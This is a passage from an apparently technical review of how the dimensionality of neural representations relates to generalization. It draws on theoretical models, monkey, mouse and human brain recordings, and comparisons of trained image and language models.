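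This bound is weak as an explanation of generalization because it applies only to a network whose weights do not depend on the N examples. If losses are bounded, such a network's average loss over N examples is already within roughly 1/√N of its true value, whatever the dimension, which is a stronger guarantee than N^(−1/d) when d is above 2. The theorem does not cover the examples a network trained on, because those do affect its weights. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this dependence when they estimate dimension from held-out data, but their experiments still use the training set for the training error. The theorem therefore does not explain any correlation between low dimension and good generalization in trained networks, though such a correlation is still evidence in its own right.

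### How many directions to keep

A network that learns in two stages can use plentiful unlabelled data to select which directions to keep. Njaradi and colleagues solve a simple version of this setup exactly. The first stage keeps the top m principal components of the unlabelled inputs. The second fits a linear regression to n labelled examples using only those m directions.

Keeping too few directions discards information the task needs, while keeping too many makes the regression unreliable. As long as m is less than n, the random part of the error is proportional to

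(m/n) / (1 − m/n)

With 1,000 labelled examples, this factor is 0.11 for 100 directions, 1 for 500 and 9 for 900. It grows without limit as the number of directions, m, approaches the number of examples, n, then falls again once m is larger than n.

Compressing the inputs to their leading principal components helps when labelled examples are scarce but unlabelled data are plentiful. If unlabelled data are scarce too, the estimated components are unreliable, and it is safer to keep them all. If labelled examples are plentiful, the regression can find the useful directions without compression. Stronger compression is better when the labels are noisy or the task depends mainly on the direction in which the inputs vary most.

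Njaradi and colleagues tested these predictions on Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. When they trained linear probes on 2,000 labelled examples of positive and negative sentences, later checkpoints benefited from keeping fewer directions. With only about 100 examples, the best number of directions was high again. They suggest that the information needed for the task was not in the highest-variance directions, so discarding lower-variance directions would do more harm than good.

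### Four terms that determine the error

A representation may have to serve many tasks, including some that did not exist when the network learned it. Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, derived a formula for the average error over such tasks, and *Nature Neuroscience* published the work in 2026. In their model, several latent variables determine each stimulus, such as an object's size, position and angle. Each task divides the stimuli in two with a flat boundary at a random angle through the space of these variables. A linear readout learns the task from N labelled examples by taking the average activity for "yes" minus the average for "no" as its weights. If the activity is Gaussian and there are many neurons, variables and examples, then

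error = (1/π) · arctan √( π/(2N·C²·PR) + 1/F + 1/S − 1 )

The error falls when any one of four quantities rises and the others stay the same:

- PR is the participation ratio of the neural activity.
- C, the neural-latent correlation, measures how much of the activity follows the latent variables. It is the sum of the squared covariances between every neuron and every variable, divided by the total variance of the neurons times the total variance of the variables.
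- F, the signal-signal factorization, reaches its maximum of 1 when the variables lie along perpendicular directions with equal variance.
- S, the signal-noise factorization, grows as noise moves out of the directions that encode the variables, and is infinite when none is left there.

For example, suppose that a population encodes ten independent variables along ten perpendicular directions, with a variance of 1 in each. Then add noise with a total variance of 10 in other directions, perpendicular to the first ten. The formula gives these errors:

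| Noise | Participation ratio | Error after 100 examples | Error after 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| Spread over 5 directions | 13.3 | 19.2% | 6.8% |
| Spread over 50 directions | 33.3 | 13.0% | 4.3% |

The two noisy rows differ only in participation ratio, and the row with the higher ratio has the lower error. A readout trained on few examples has random errors in its weights, and these matter most when they fall along directions in which a new stimulus has strong noise. When the same amount of noise is spread over more directions, its effects average out.

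Both noisy populations, though, have a higher participation ratio and a higher error than the population in the noiseless row. The noise halves C, from 0.1 to 0.05, which outweighs the gain in dimension. The total variance of the neurons cancels out of the product C²·PR, and adding activity unrelated to the variables always makes that product smaller. A rise in the participation ratio therefore indicates lower error only if it does not come from such activity.

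The number of examples, N, divides only the term that contains C and PR, so both matter less as N grows. F and S set a minimum error that more data cannot reduce. That minimum is zero in the table, but if the population left out five of the ten variables, F would be 0.5 and the error could never fall below 25%.

Wakhloo and colleagues found the same trade-off between terms inside a trained network. Each nonlinear step raised the participation ratio and lowered the correlation, and each linear step did the reverse, but the error barely changed between steps. John (2026) concludes more generally in *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* that two very different neural codes can perform equally well for different geometric reasons.

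### Why the best code starts out compressed

The formula also gives the best possible code for a given number of examples. It encodes independent variables along perpendicular directions, and a variable with variance ω gets neural variance in proportion to

ω / (2Nω + π × total variance of all the variables)

Suppose ten variables have a variance of 10 and ten have a variance of 1. Because the boundaries are random, the answer to a typical task depends mostly on the ten high-variance variables. With 10 examples, the best code gives each high-variance variable 6.7 times as much neural variance as each low-variance one, and its participation ratio is 12.9. With 100 examples, the factor is 2.3 and the participation ratio is 17.3. With 1,000 examples, the neural variance is nearly even across all twenty variables, and the participation ratio is 19.9.

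A weak variable affects few answers, but its direction still adds random error to the readout's weights. Until there are enough examples to learn how the variable affects the task, giving it little variance does less harm. The best code for scarce data is therefore low-dimensional. A higher participation ratio lowers the error when the other terms are fixed, but here, giving more variance to the weak variables also reduces the correlation.

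If learning moves towards the best code, dimension should rise as examples accumulate. Wakhloo and colleagues saw this rise in artificial networks during training, and the published paper also reports it in rats. But the theory covers only tasks with flat boundaries in the space of the latent variables, which excludes rules like exclusive-or, for which nonlinear mixing is most useful. It also assumes that the test stimuli come from the same distribution as the training stimuli. In The Transmitter's *Error equation predicts brain's ability to generalize*, Valeria Fascianelli, who led the monkey study described earlier, cautions that dimension may instead shrink over time when an animal has to find a hidden rule among many visual features.

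### How training on many tasks produces abstract codes

The best code in this theory is abstract, meaning that each variable has its own direction whatever the values of the others. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* tested whether ordinary training produces such a code, using five latent variables. A first network turned the variables into a deliberately tangled representation with a participation ratio of about 190. Readouts from this representation that were trained on one half of a variable's range did much worse on the other half. A second network took the tangled representation as input and learned yes-or-no tasks, each with a random flat boundary in the space of the five variables.

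The representation in the last hidden layer depended on the number of tasks. With one task, it collapsed to a single direction that encoded the answer. With two, it was mostly two-dimensional. Once there were at least as many tasks as variables, it represented all five variables abstractly. The method also worked with reinforcement learning, and when most tasks were not closely related to the variables.

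A plausible reason is that a linear output has to compute every task's answer from the last hidden layer. The answers all depend on the same five variables, so five directions are enough for any number of tasks, and the network can discard other information about its input. With only one task, it can discard four of the variables as well.

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel provide theoretical guarantees for agents that solve many classification tasks optimally while accumulating evidence over time. The geometry resembles triangulation. An optimal agent's confidence in an answer reflects how far the stimulus is from that task's boundary, and the distances to five boundaries at different angles are enough to locate a point in a five-dimensional space. The guarantee requires optimal performance, which real training only approximates.

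In these simulations, generalization to new conditions improves when dimensionality falls from 190 to about five, but when it falls to one, the representation loses every variable that the single task does not use. Someone who did not know how many variables there were could not tell from the size of the drop which of these had happened.

### How parallelism can rise and then fall

In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) worked out how abstraction changes during training in a case that can be solved exactly. A linear network with one hidden layer learns to map inputs that differ in shape and colour to targets. Its activity has one component for shape, one for colour and one for their interaction (the exclusive-or). Let ν be the variance of the interaction component divided by that of the shape component. This ratio corresponds to h² in the four-point example,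 so the parallelism of shape is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν).

The inputs and the targets each have a ratio of their own, ν_in and ν_out, and together these determine where parallelism ends up:

final parallelism = (1 − √(ν_in·ν_out)) / (1 + √(ν_in·ν_out))

If the targets only label shape and colour, ν_out is 0 and the final parallelism is 1, however tangled the inputs are. If the inputs form a tetrahedron (ν_in = 1) and the targets have ν_out = 0.25, the final parallelism is (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.33. Yang and colleagues note that the interaction may not be negligible when a model learns to predict the next word, because the target is a sample from a distribution rather than a designed label.

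Parallelism can be much higher during training than at the end. When the weights start out very small, each component at first grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to its strength in the inputs times its strength in the targets. In the example, the interaction grows at a quarter of the rate of shape. By the time the variance of the shape component has increased 10,000-fold, that of the interaction has increased only 10-fold. The growth of shape then slows as the network learns it, and the interaction partly catches up. If the three components start out equal, and colour behaves like shape, the layer goes through these stages:

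| Stage of training | Interaction variance ÷ shape variance | Parallelism of shape | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Shape variance up 10,000-fold | 0.001 | 0.998 | 2.00 |
| End | 0.5 | 0.33 | 2.78 |

The training loss falls throughout, even as the network's shape readout transfers less well between colours. The smaller the initial weights, the closer parallelism gets to 1 and the longer it stays there. With extremely small initial weights, high parallelism can look permanent in any training run of ordinary length.

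Depth raises the final parallelism if the targets are more abstract than the inputs. In the same example, the last hidden layer reaches a parallelism of 0.52 in a network with five hidden layers, compared with 0.33 in a network with one. Nonlinear units can change the outcome. With ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, even perfectly clean targets guarantee a final parallelism of 1 only if the interaction is no stronger than shape in the inputs. When the interaction dominates the inputs, parallelism approaches −1.

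The exact solution assumes that there are only two variables, that the components are perpendicular, and that the readout adjusts instantly to every change in the hidden layer. These are strong assumptions, but when Yang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on images of coloured shapes, parallelism peaked higher with smaller initial weights and ended higher in deeper networks, as the theory predicts. They also prove that, in very wide networks, two common kinds of nonlinearity never strengthen parallelism and usually weaken it. When they removed the nonlinearity just before the layer they measured in Gemma 4 E2B, a Google language model, parallelism rose for all 18 translation pairs they tested, such as English to Spanish. However, probe accuracy on new cases improved by only about one percentage point on average.

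### What dimension alone can predict

The firmest prediction is that low dimension limits capability. A linear readout cannot learn a rule that needs more directions than the layer has, so many tasks cannot be learned this way from a layer with few linear directions. Intrinsic dimension also helps predict how much data a network needs to generalize in-distribution, if the networks being compared are about equally smooth.

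The theories differ on whether dimension should rise or fall as generalization improves. It rises with the number of examples in Wakhloo and colleagues' theory, but falls when a network learns many tasks from a tangled input. In Yang and colleagues' example, it falls and then partly recovers, and the recovery coincides with worse transfer. To interpret a change in the trend, developers would need to know how the representation was arranged beforehand and which variables the training tasks depend on.

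These theories do not link dimension to the choice of goal. If one copy of the multi-task network learned a single task about shape and another a single task about colour, both would collapse to one dimension.

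## Evidence from recordings in animal and human brains

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, helps monkeys and people follow rules. Neuroscientists have long disagreed about the dimension of its activity. Some recordings suggest that the activity varies along as many directions as the task allows, while others suggest that it varies along only the few that the task requires. The recordings seem to differ partly because dimension falls as an animal learns.

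### High dimension when monkeys answer correctly

In an influential 2013 study, two monkeys had to remember two pictures and their order. The first picture was one of four, and the second was one of the other three. The monkeys then had to recognize the sequence in some blocks of trials and reproduce it with eye movements in others. With the two tasks, there were 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions.

The researchers analysed 237 prefrontal neurons and estimated the dimension of their responses across 24 task conditions. If a linear readout can learn N of the 2^24 ways of assigning yes or no to the conditions, the estimated dimension is log₂ N, so the maximum is 24. While the monkeys held both pictures in memory, the estimate rose to 24 as the researchers added neurons, including artificial ones made by relabelling the pictures in real responses. Simulated neurons that each responded to only one aspect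 of the task gave fewer than 8 dimensions.

The researchers then compared correct and incorrect trials in the version where monkeys had to reproduce the sequence, which has 12 conditions. The dimension was close to 12 when the monkeys were right and significantly lower when they were wrong. A readout could identify both pictures equally well on either kind of trial, so the monkeys had not simply forgotten them when they made errors. The part of each neuron's response that depended on combinations of variables was weaker on incorrect trials. When the researchers removed that part from the data, correct and incorrect trials had about the same dimension.

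Mice show a similar effect in a navigation task where the rewarded direction depends on the exclusive-or of two cues. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports that each cell in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, carried 86% less information about the exclusive-or on trials when the mice turned the wrong way. The drop was smaller in the primary visual cortex.

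Both experiments link the mixing of variables to capability, but not to generalization, because the animals were performing familiar tasks. They also don't show what causes this link. The monkey researchers suggested that influences from outside the task might disrupt the mixing on some trials, so something else, such as distraction, could cause both the fall in dimension and the mistake.

### Abstract and high-dimensional at the same time

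Bernardi and colleagues asked whether a brain area can keep this flexibility and still encode variables abstractly. On each trial, two monkeys saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct responses and the rewards changed for all four images at once, without warning, so the monkeys had to infer which of two hidden contexts they were in. After seeing the rules change for one or more images, they did better than chance on images they had not yet seen in the new context.

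Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and in two parts of the prefrontal cortex. Just before an image appeared, shattering dimension was between 0.70 and 0.75 in all three areas. Cross-condition generalization was above chance for the context and for whether the previous trial had brought a reward. To test whether a perfectly regular code could explain both results, they simulated one with the eight conditions at the corners of a box, and adjusted the sides of the box to match the generalization in the recordings. In 100 simulations for each area, the shattering dimension never reached the recorded value.

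In the second after the image appeared, shattering dimension rose to about 0.88. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an ordinary readout of context was right about 90% of the time, but cross-condition generalization for context was at chance. In the same period, the planned action and the expected reward were abstract in all three areas. A representation can thus be abstract for some variables and not for others, and which variables are abstract can change within a second.

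When the monkeys made mistakes, cross-condition generalization for context fell by 0.107 in the hippocampus and by 0.069 and 0.065 in the two prefrontal areas. Ordinary readout accuracy did not fall significantly, which suggests that performance depends on how neurons encode the context and not only on whether they do. However, in the prefrontal areas, ordinary accuracy fell by nearly as much as generalization did (0.063 and 0.053), and the estimates were about three times as uncertain, so a real loss of information about context could easily have gone undetected.

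### Learning a rule from the first session

Researchers have typically studied abstract codes after learning was complete, as Kimmel, Stachenfeld and colleagues point out in *Neural representations supporting generalization under continual learning*. Wójcik and colleagues instead recorded from their two macaques for five weeks, starting with the animals' first session on the task.

On each trial, the monkeys saw a colour, blue or green, and then a shape, a square or a diamond. Only blue with a square or green with a diamond led to a reward. The shape could also be narrow or wide, but this did not affect the reward. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, and the trial ended if they looked away. Over the weeks, they looked away more and more selectively on unrewarded trials, so the researchers could tell that they were learning the rule.

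Wójcik and colleagues compared the recorded neurons with two models. They measured how much each neuron's firing rate changed with colour, shape and the exclusive-or of the two. These three numbers are the neuron's preferences. In the random model, the preferences are independent draws from the same bell curve, so the population encodes all three variables about equally. In the minimal model, neurons respond only to the exclusive-or, because that is all the monkey needs to predict the reward.

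The minimal model also saves energy. Wójcik and colleagues showed mathematically that it is the best way to make the exclusive-or readable while keeping overall firing low. Small artificial networks learned the same solution when training penalized high activity, and kept randomly mixed preferences when it did not.

The two models make different predictions, shown here for many neurons without noise:

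| | Random model | Minimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of preferences for colour, shape and exclusive-or | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 3 |
| Variables open to a linear readout | All three | Exclusive-or only |
| Cross-condition generalization for the exclusive-or | At chance | Perfect |
| Participation ratio | 3 | 1 |
| First principal component's share of the variance | 1/3 | 1 |

The researchers divided the sessions into four stages of learning. For each stage, they calculated the covariance matrix of the neurons' preferences and measured its distance from the matrix that each model predicts. In the first two stages, the preferences of the experiment's 376 neurons were indistinguishable from the random model's predictions. In the last two, they had moved significantly away from those predictions and towards the minimal model's.

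The readouts changed in the same direction. Colour, shape and width became harder to decode, but the exclusive-or did not, so it is unlikely that the monkeys were just losing interest or that the recordings were getting worse. Shattering dimension, measured over the eight combinations of colour, shape and width, also fell.

The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 0.466 to 0.581. The table's two extremes are 0.333 and 1, so the representation moved only part of the way towards the minimal model. The participation ratio was between 2.3 and 2.8 at the start and between 1.9 and 2.4 at the end, depending on how the other two components divide the remaining variance.

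Cross-condition generalization for the exclusive-or rose strongly during learning. In this task, the exclusive-or is true exactly when a reward is coming, so a general signal of expected reward, or preparation to drink the reward, would produce the same result as learning an abstract rule.

Wójcik and colleagues addressed this problem in two ways. They re-analysed older recordings from four monkeys that had learned to report whether two shapes matched, which is also an exclusive-or task. Correct answers earned a reward whether or not the shapes matched, so the rule did not predict reward. After training, neural activity had again moved closer to the minimal model. The researchers also ran a second experiment with their own two monkeys.

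### The same rule with new colours

The second experiment added two new colours, pink and khaki. One followed the same rule as blue and the other the same rule as green. The researchers recorded 356 neurons and concentrated on the half-second after the colour appeared but before the shape did, when the monkeys could not yet know whether they would get a reward. The context, meaning which of the two rules the colour signalled, was relevant at that moment, but whether the colour belonged to the old or the new pair was not.

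At first, the neurons mainly distinguished old colours from new ones. In the second stage, their preferences resembled the random model, and in the last two stages they moved towards the minimal model. Shattering dimension fell, as in the first experiment. The difference between old and new colours became harder to decode from the neurons' activity, while the context remained as easy to decode as before.

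The context code also became more abstract. In the first stage, a neuron's preference between blue and green was not significantly correlated with its preference between the corresponding new colours (−0.15). By the last stage, the correlation was 0.37, and a context readout trained on one pair of colours worked about as well on the other pair as an ordinary context readout did.

The monkeys' behaviour started to generalize weeks before the context code finished aligning and its dimension stopped falling. In their first three sessions with the new colours, they were already better at giving up on unrewarded trials than they had been in their first three sessions with the original pair. The code for the exclusive-or transferred to the new colours from the start, which may explain this early advantage. In this case, testing whether the exclusive-or code transferred would have given an earlier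 sign of generalization than a fall in dimension.

Wójcik and colleagues moved their electrodes before every session, so they recorded different neurons at each stage of learning. They also pooled the neurons of both monkeys. The results therefore show how the population changed, but cannot show whether individual neurons switched from one preference to another.

### Why prefrontal recordings disagree

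The monkeys that remembered two pictures had a nearly maximal prefrontal dimension after long training, while the dimension fell in Wójcik and colleagues' monkeys. The tasks explain some of this difference, because a monkey has to retain both pictures and their order to reproduce a sequence but needs only the exclusive-or to predict a reward.

Wójcik and colleagues suggest that training also matters. Their monkeys trained on the complete task from the first session, and the width of the shape was never relevant. In many other experiments, animals learn a task piece by piece, or the same information is relevant in one block of trials and irrelevant in the next. An animal with that experience has a reason to keep encoding information it does not currently need.

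Studies can also disagree because they measure at different moments. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* describes monkeys that judged whether two numbers were the same. Their prefrontal neurons first encoded the numbers in detail, together with their order. The neurons then encoded the decision in a low-dimensional form that did not depend on the numbers, and a readout of the decision worked on pairs of numbers not used to train it. Researchers who measured the first period would report a richer code than those who measured the second, even in the same neurons on the same trial.

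The choice of measure probably explains less. The count of learnable yes-or-no rules and shattering dimension both depend on what a linear readout can do, so they should usually rise and fall together.

The dimension of prefrontal activity may not reveal which rule a person is following. In a brain-imaging experiment, 20 people practised two sorting tasks with stimuli that combined two visual features and a spoken word. In the first task, the answer depended on all three. In the second, the spoken word told people which visual feature to use. Shattering dimension in the left prefrontal cortex was 0.528 for the first task and 0.526 for the second, both barely above chance and not significantly different from each other. But cross-condition generalization was higher for the answer in the first task and for the spoken word in the second.

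Compression may also reduce flexibility. In *The Effect of Representational Compression on Flexibility Across Learning* (2025), people and artificial networks learned a rule and then had to switch to a different feature of the stimuli. Both were less flexible after longer training on the first rule. In the networks, more compressed representations needed more reorganization, and adding a training objective that kept dimension high reduced the inflexibility. By this account, a fall in dimension could mean that a learner has mastered one task and become worse at learning the next.

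### Recordings from people

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients to find the source of their seizures, which also lets researchers record single human neurons. *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (2024), by Courellis and colleagues, reports on patients who had to infer a hidden context, much as Bernardi and colleagues' monkeys did. The team combined recordings from thousands of neurons, according to Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, where one of the researchers works.

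Some patients learned to infer the context and others did not. When patients succeeded, neurons in their hippocampus encoded both the context and the images abstractly. The geometry was similar whether they had learned by trial and error or from spoken instructions. This is encouraging for AI developers because an abstract code for a hidden variable appeared together with the ability to use that variable, though the comparison does not show whether the code or the ability came first.

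The researchers also recorded from the amygdala, the medial frontal cortex and the ventral temporal cortex, but found the effect only in the hippocampus. In *The shape of our thoughts*, a summary for general readers, they note that in monkeys, by contrast, the prefrontal cortex also encodes context abstractly. The human frontal cortex can represent context in other tasks, though. In a later dissertation, Courellis (2025) reports that the state of context neurons in the medial frontal cortex just after an instruction predicted how much switching tasks impaired a patient's performance.

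Most other human evidence comes from functional MRI, which estimates neural activity from changes in blood oxygen. Each measurement combines the activity of a very large number of neurons. Scanning is much easier than surgery, so researchers can compare more people, and they have found that better performance sometimes goes with higher dimension and sometimes with lower:

- Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Higher-dimensional neural representations predict better episodic memory*, scanned 468 people who were memorizing names for faces. Those whose brains represented the faces with more dimensions remembered the names better.
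- Tenderra and Theves, in *Human intelligence relates to neural measures of cognitive map formation*, found that people with lower fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, had higher-dimensional representations in the hippocampus.
- *Dimensionality and Topological Stability of Neural Representations in the Human Brain* followed students through a university course. Lower intrinsic dimension predicted better results in the angular gyrus, an area that supports abstract concepts. Higher intrinsic dimension predicted better results in the temporal fusiform cortex, which handles complex perception.

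These results may all be correct. Learning which name belongs to which face requires telling similar faces apart, which favours many directions. Tenderra and Theves found lower-dimensional geometries in people with higher fluid intelligence, which suggests that these people had linked more of what they learned into a common structure. The students' results fit the same pattern, since having few directions helped in an area for concepts and having many helped in an area for perception.

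Two measures of dimensionality can also move in opposite directions in the same people. In *Effective learning is accompanied by high-dimensional and efficient representations of neural activity* (2019), by Tang and colleagues, 20 adults spent four days learning the monetary values of 12 unfamiliar shapes, and the researchers measured average activity in 83 brain regions. In fast learners, a readout could separate the shapes in more ways, so the task-relevant dimension was higher, but their activity as a whole occupied a more compact space. Whether fast learners had "higher-dimensional" brain activity therefore depends on the measure.

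Comparisons between people can't show that dimension causes good performance. Noisier responses tend to raise estimates of dimension based on eigenvalues and lower those based on readouts, so differences in attention or scan quality could produce a correlation in either direction. Following the same people as they learn is more informative. Kimmel and colleagues did this with functional MRI while people transferred a rule from one version of a task to another. As people learned, activity in the hippocampus increasingly reflected knowledge that applied across versions. A related signal in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes, was stronger in people who did better on trials that required this knowledge.

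### Changing dimension by blocking a signal

*Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* reports an intervention in the brain. While two monkeys reached for targets on a screen, electrical stimulation temporarily blocked signals from the cerebellum, a structure that helps correct movements. Without these signals, the motor cortex's activity before each movement had a higher dimension, and generalization from one target to another became worse in both neural activity and movement. In a computer model, simple low-dimensional feedback was enough to reproduce the benefit of an intact cerebellum.

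This is the most direct evidence from brains that higher dimension can impair generalization. But the block also made the monkeys' movements more variable and reduced how much they learned from each error by 22%. The higher dimension may therefore have been one of several effects of the missing signals, rather than the reason generalization suffered.

Like most of the monkey experiments, this one used only two animals. Recording hundreds of neurons from two monkeys can produce very small error bars, but these mostly measure uncertainty about those two brains. Fascianelli and colleagues recorded two monkeys that performed the same task equally accurately but had different neural geometries, so another pair could well differ. Laboratory tasks also have few conditions. With four combinations of colour and shape, the average responses can span at most three directions, and it is unclear whether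 a fall from roughly three dimensions to two resembles anything in a network with thousands of units and millions of inputs.

### A rule about reward is not a goal

In Wójcik and colleagues' main experiments, the monkeys made no choices and only had to keep looking at the screen to receive a reward that depended on colour and shape. They learned to predict the reward, but presumably wanted it as much in the first session as in the last. The fall in dimension therefore accompanied a change in their knowledge, with no evidence of a change in their goal. The context in Bernardi and colleagues' task is also knowledge, about which responses currently work.

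None of these recordings included a test that separated two outcomes that had always occurred together in training, as moving the coin does in CoinRun. Even with such a test, dimension might not have revealed which outcome an animal was pursuing. Suppose a tone had always accompanied the reward, and one monkey wanted the drink while another had come to want the tone. Both would need the exclusive-or to predict what they wanted, so under the minimal model they would have the same one-dimensional code.

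## Evidence from comparing trained networks

Machine-learning researchers can download dozens of trained networks, run the same pictures through all of them and check whether dimension predicts accuracy, whereas neuroscientists can rarely record from more than a few animals. Most of this work uses image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Researchers usually measure the last hidden layer, because a linear readout of that layer gives the network's answer. The two most common data sets are ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of very small pictures.

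### Low intrinsic dimension and high accuracy

The best-known result comes from *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019), which applied the TwoNN estimator to 14 networks trained on ImageNet. The last hidden layer had between 512 and 4,096 units, but its representations of about 2,000 training pictures had an intrinsic dimension of about 12 in ResNet-152, the deepest network, and about 25 in AlexNet, an older one. Networks with a lower dimension in this layer tended to make fewer mistakes on new pictures of the same classes. The correlation between dimension and test error was 0.94 across the networks and 0.99 among the five ResNets.

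The measured dimension depends heavily on the layer, and also on the measure used. In most of these networks, the intrinsic dimension of images from a single class rose to a peak, typically 100 to 120, about a third of the way through the network and then fell steadily. In the last hidden layer of the VGG-16 network, capturing 90% of the variance took about 200 principal components, although the intrinsic dimension was only about 18, so the points lie on a strongly curved surface. Across layers, the number of principal components followed much the same course in networks with random weights as in trained ones, so we can infer little about learning from it.

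Ansuini and colleagues also trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorize. Its last hidden layer kept a high intrinsic dimension. This suggests that low dimension accompanies learning a rule that generalizes, rather than merely fitting the training data. However, the 14 networks came from only three families, and the deeper ResNets were both more accurate and lower-dimensional, so depth could explain both.

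The dimension of a network's representations also depends on the images it processes. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *Pre-processing and Compression*, trained six kinds of network on eleven data sets. Intrinsic dimension peaked 57% of the way through networks trained on everyday images but only 35% of the way through those trained on medical scans. The peak was roughly double the intrinsic dimension of the images, and the two correlated at 0.89. Comparing two networks' dimensions is therefore only informative if both process the same inputs.

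### Models trained without labels

Mordacq and colleagues extended the comparison to 33 image models, most of them trained on unlabelled pictures or on pictures paired with text. Their method, IdEst, estimates intrinsic dimension from spanning trees. They measured each model's quality by training a linear probe to classify pictures. The rank correlation between dimension and probe accuracy was about −0.8 on four data sets, where −1 would mean that the two orderings were exactly reversed. Dimensions measured on ImageNet also predicted accuracy on other data sets, including one of plant and animal species.

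The method is fast and needs no labels. For the largest DINOv2 model, it took 13 minutes, compared with 323 for training a probe. But choosing the model with the lowest dimension did not always work. Mordacq and colleagues trained many versions of several models with different settings, then used each measure to choose a version of each model. For I-JEPA, the version with the lowest intrinsic dimension scored 66.4%, just below the best score of 66.5%, while the version with the highest effective rank scored 61.9%. For VICReg, the version with the highest effective rank was the best, at 69.1%, while the one with the lowest intrinsic dimension scored 65.5%.

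Effective rank correlated positively with accuracy across the models (0.49). However, effective rank cannot exceed the number of units in the layer, which makes comparisons between narrow and wide models unreliable. As a model called DINO improved during training, its effective rank rose and its intrinsic dimension fell.

A representation can curve into more linear directions while needing fewer coordinates to describe it, so two teams could study the same training run and correctly report opposite trends in "dimension".

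The 33 models ranged from about 20 million to 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and the reported correlation does not separate the effect of dimension from the effect of size. Models trained to match pictures with text, such as CLIP, fitted the pattern less well than the others.

### Local dimension and model size

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, asked whether the dimension of small neighbourhoods matters more than that of the whole cloud of points. They applied the maximum-likelihood estimator to each model's representations of photographs that people had viewed in a brain scanner, using increasingly large neighbourhoods.

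Among models in the ConvNeXt family, those with lower local dimension tended to have higher ImageNet accuracy, be more similar to the most accurate model, and better predict human brain activity. The researchers measured brain prediction by training a linear model to predict the response at each location in the brain from the network's activity. In an area that responds to images of bodies, the median network reached about 60% of the best score possible given the noise in the recordings.

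All three correlations weakened as the neighbourhoods grew. They persisted when the researchers used only the 1,000 closest neighbours of a single photograph, but were weaker for 1,000 photographs chosen at random. How activity varies among similar photographs therefore seems more informative than its overall spread. The correlations were also weaker, though still statistically significant, across 51 models from four families.

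Model size is a serious alternative explanation for the relationship between local dimension and accuracy. In the ConvNeXt models, log parameter count correlated at −0.76 with local dimension and 0.95 with accuracy. If dimension and accuracy were related only through size, they would still correlate at about −0.76 × 0.95 = −0.72. Yu, Ma and colleagues suggest that lower local dimension is part of the reason larger models perform better, but their results are equally compatible with lower dimension being a side effect of size.

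### Neural collapse and the number of classes

Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, did control for model size and found the opposite sign with a linear measure. Across 52 ImageNet classifiers from 13 families, the participation ratio of the final representation had a correlation of +0.50 with accuracy. Subtracting the part of each quantity that parameter count could predict raised the correlation to +0.67. The study did not control for the layer's width, which limits how high the ratio can go.

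The correlation reversed sign, to −0.96, for eight text models that classified sentences as positive or negative. The more accurate models tended to have lower participation ratios.

A phenomenon called neural collapse may explain the reversal. Late in a classifier's training, as *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) summarizes, the variation within each class vanishes, and the average activities of the C classes become equally far from one another, forming a regular shape with C − 1 dimensions. Two classes form the ends of a line, three form a triangle, and four form the tetrahedron from the earlier four-point example. All C − 1 eigenvalues are equal, so the participation ratio is C − 1.

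Complete collapse would therefore give a participation ratio of 1 for two classes and 999 for ImageNet. If better classifiers come closer to collapse, their ratio should fall towards 1 on two-class tasks and rise on ImageNet. Yadav's text models fit this account. The most accurate one had a ratio of 1.27 and the least accurate had 4.43. On a three-class task, where collapse would give 2, the best of four models had a ratio of 1.89 and the worst had 5.21.

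In one intervention, Yadav took a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and kept only the leading principal components of its last hidden layer. Accuracy fell by 0.05 percentage points with 9 of the 512 components and by 3.02 points with 8, as one would expect if ten classes need nine directions.

Another intervention added noise to the last hidden layer. Dimension rose and accuracy fell, which Yadav interprets as evidence that geometry affects performance. But noise can reduce accuracy directly while also raising the participation ratio. Accuracy also evidently does not fall by a fixed amount for a given rise in dimension. In one network the ratio rose from 9.8 to about 229 and accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, whereas in another the ratio rose by 666 and accuracy fell by 75.7 points.

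Neural collapse could also reconcile Yadav's results with those of Ansuini and colleagues. When the representations of images in each class move closer together, locating them takes fewer coordinates, so intrinsic dimension falls. If the averages of the 1,000 classes spread out evenly at the same time, the participation ratio rises.

Collapse is less useful when the correct output is a continuous quantity. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (Dong, Adhikari and colleagues, 2025) studies networks trained to imitate experts controlling simulated robots. One robot needed two independent joint commands, so its targets had an intrinsic dimension of 2. With a strong enough penalty on large weights, the network's last hidden layer collapsed onto a curve, which has dimension 1. A linear readout can only turn a curve into another curve, so it cannot produce the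 full range of commands.

Across five robots, the collapsed networks had higher test errors, and their last hidden layer typically had a lower intrinsic dimension than the targets. Among networks whose last hidden layer had a higher intrinsic dimension than the targets, lower dimension went with better generalization when data were scarce or noisy. The best dimension therefore depends on the output. A robot's commands must change continuously with its position, whereas a class label requires no variation within a class.

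### When compression hurts

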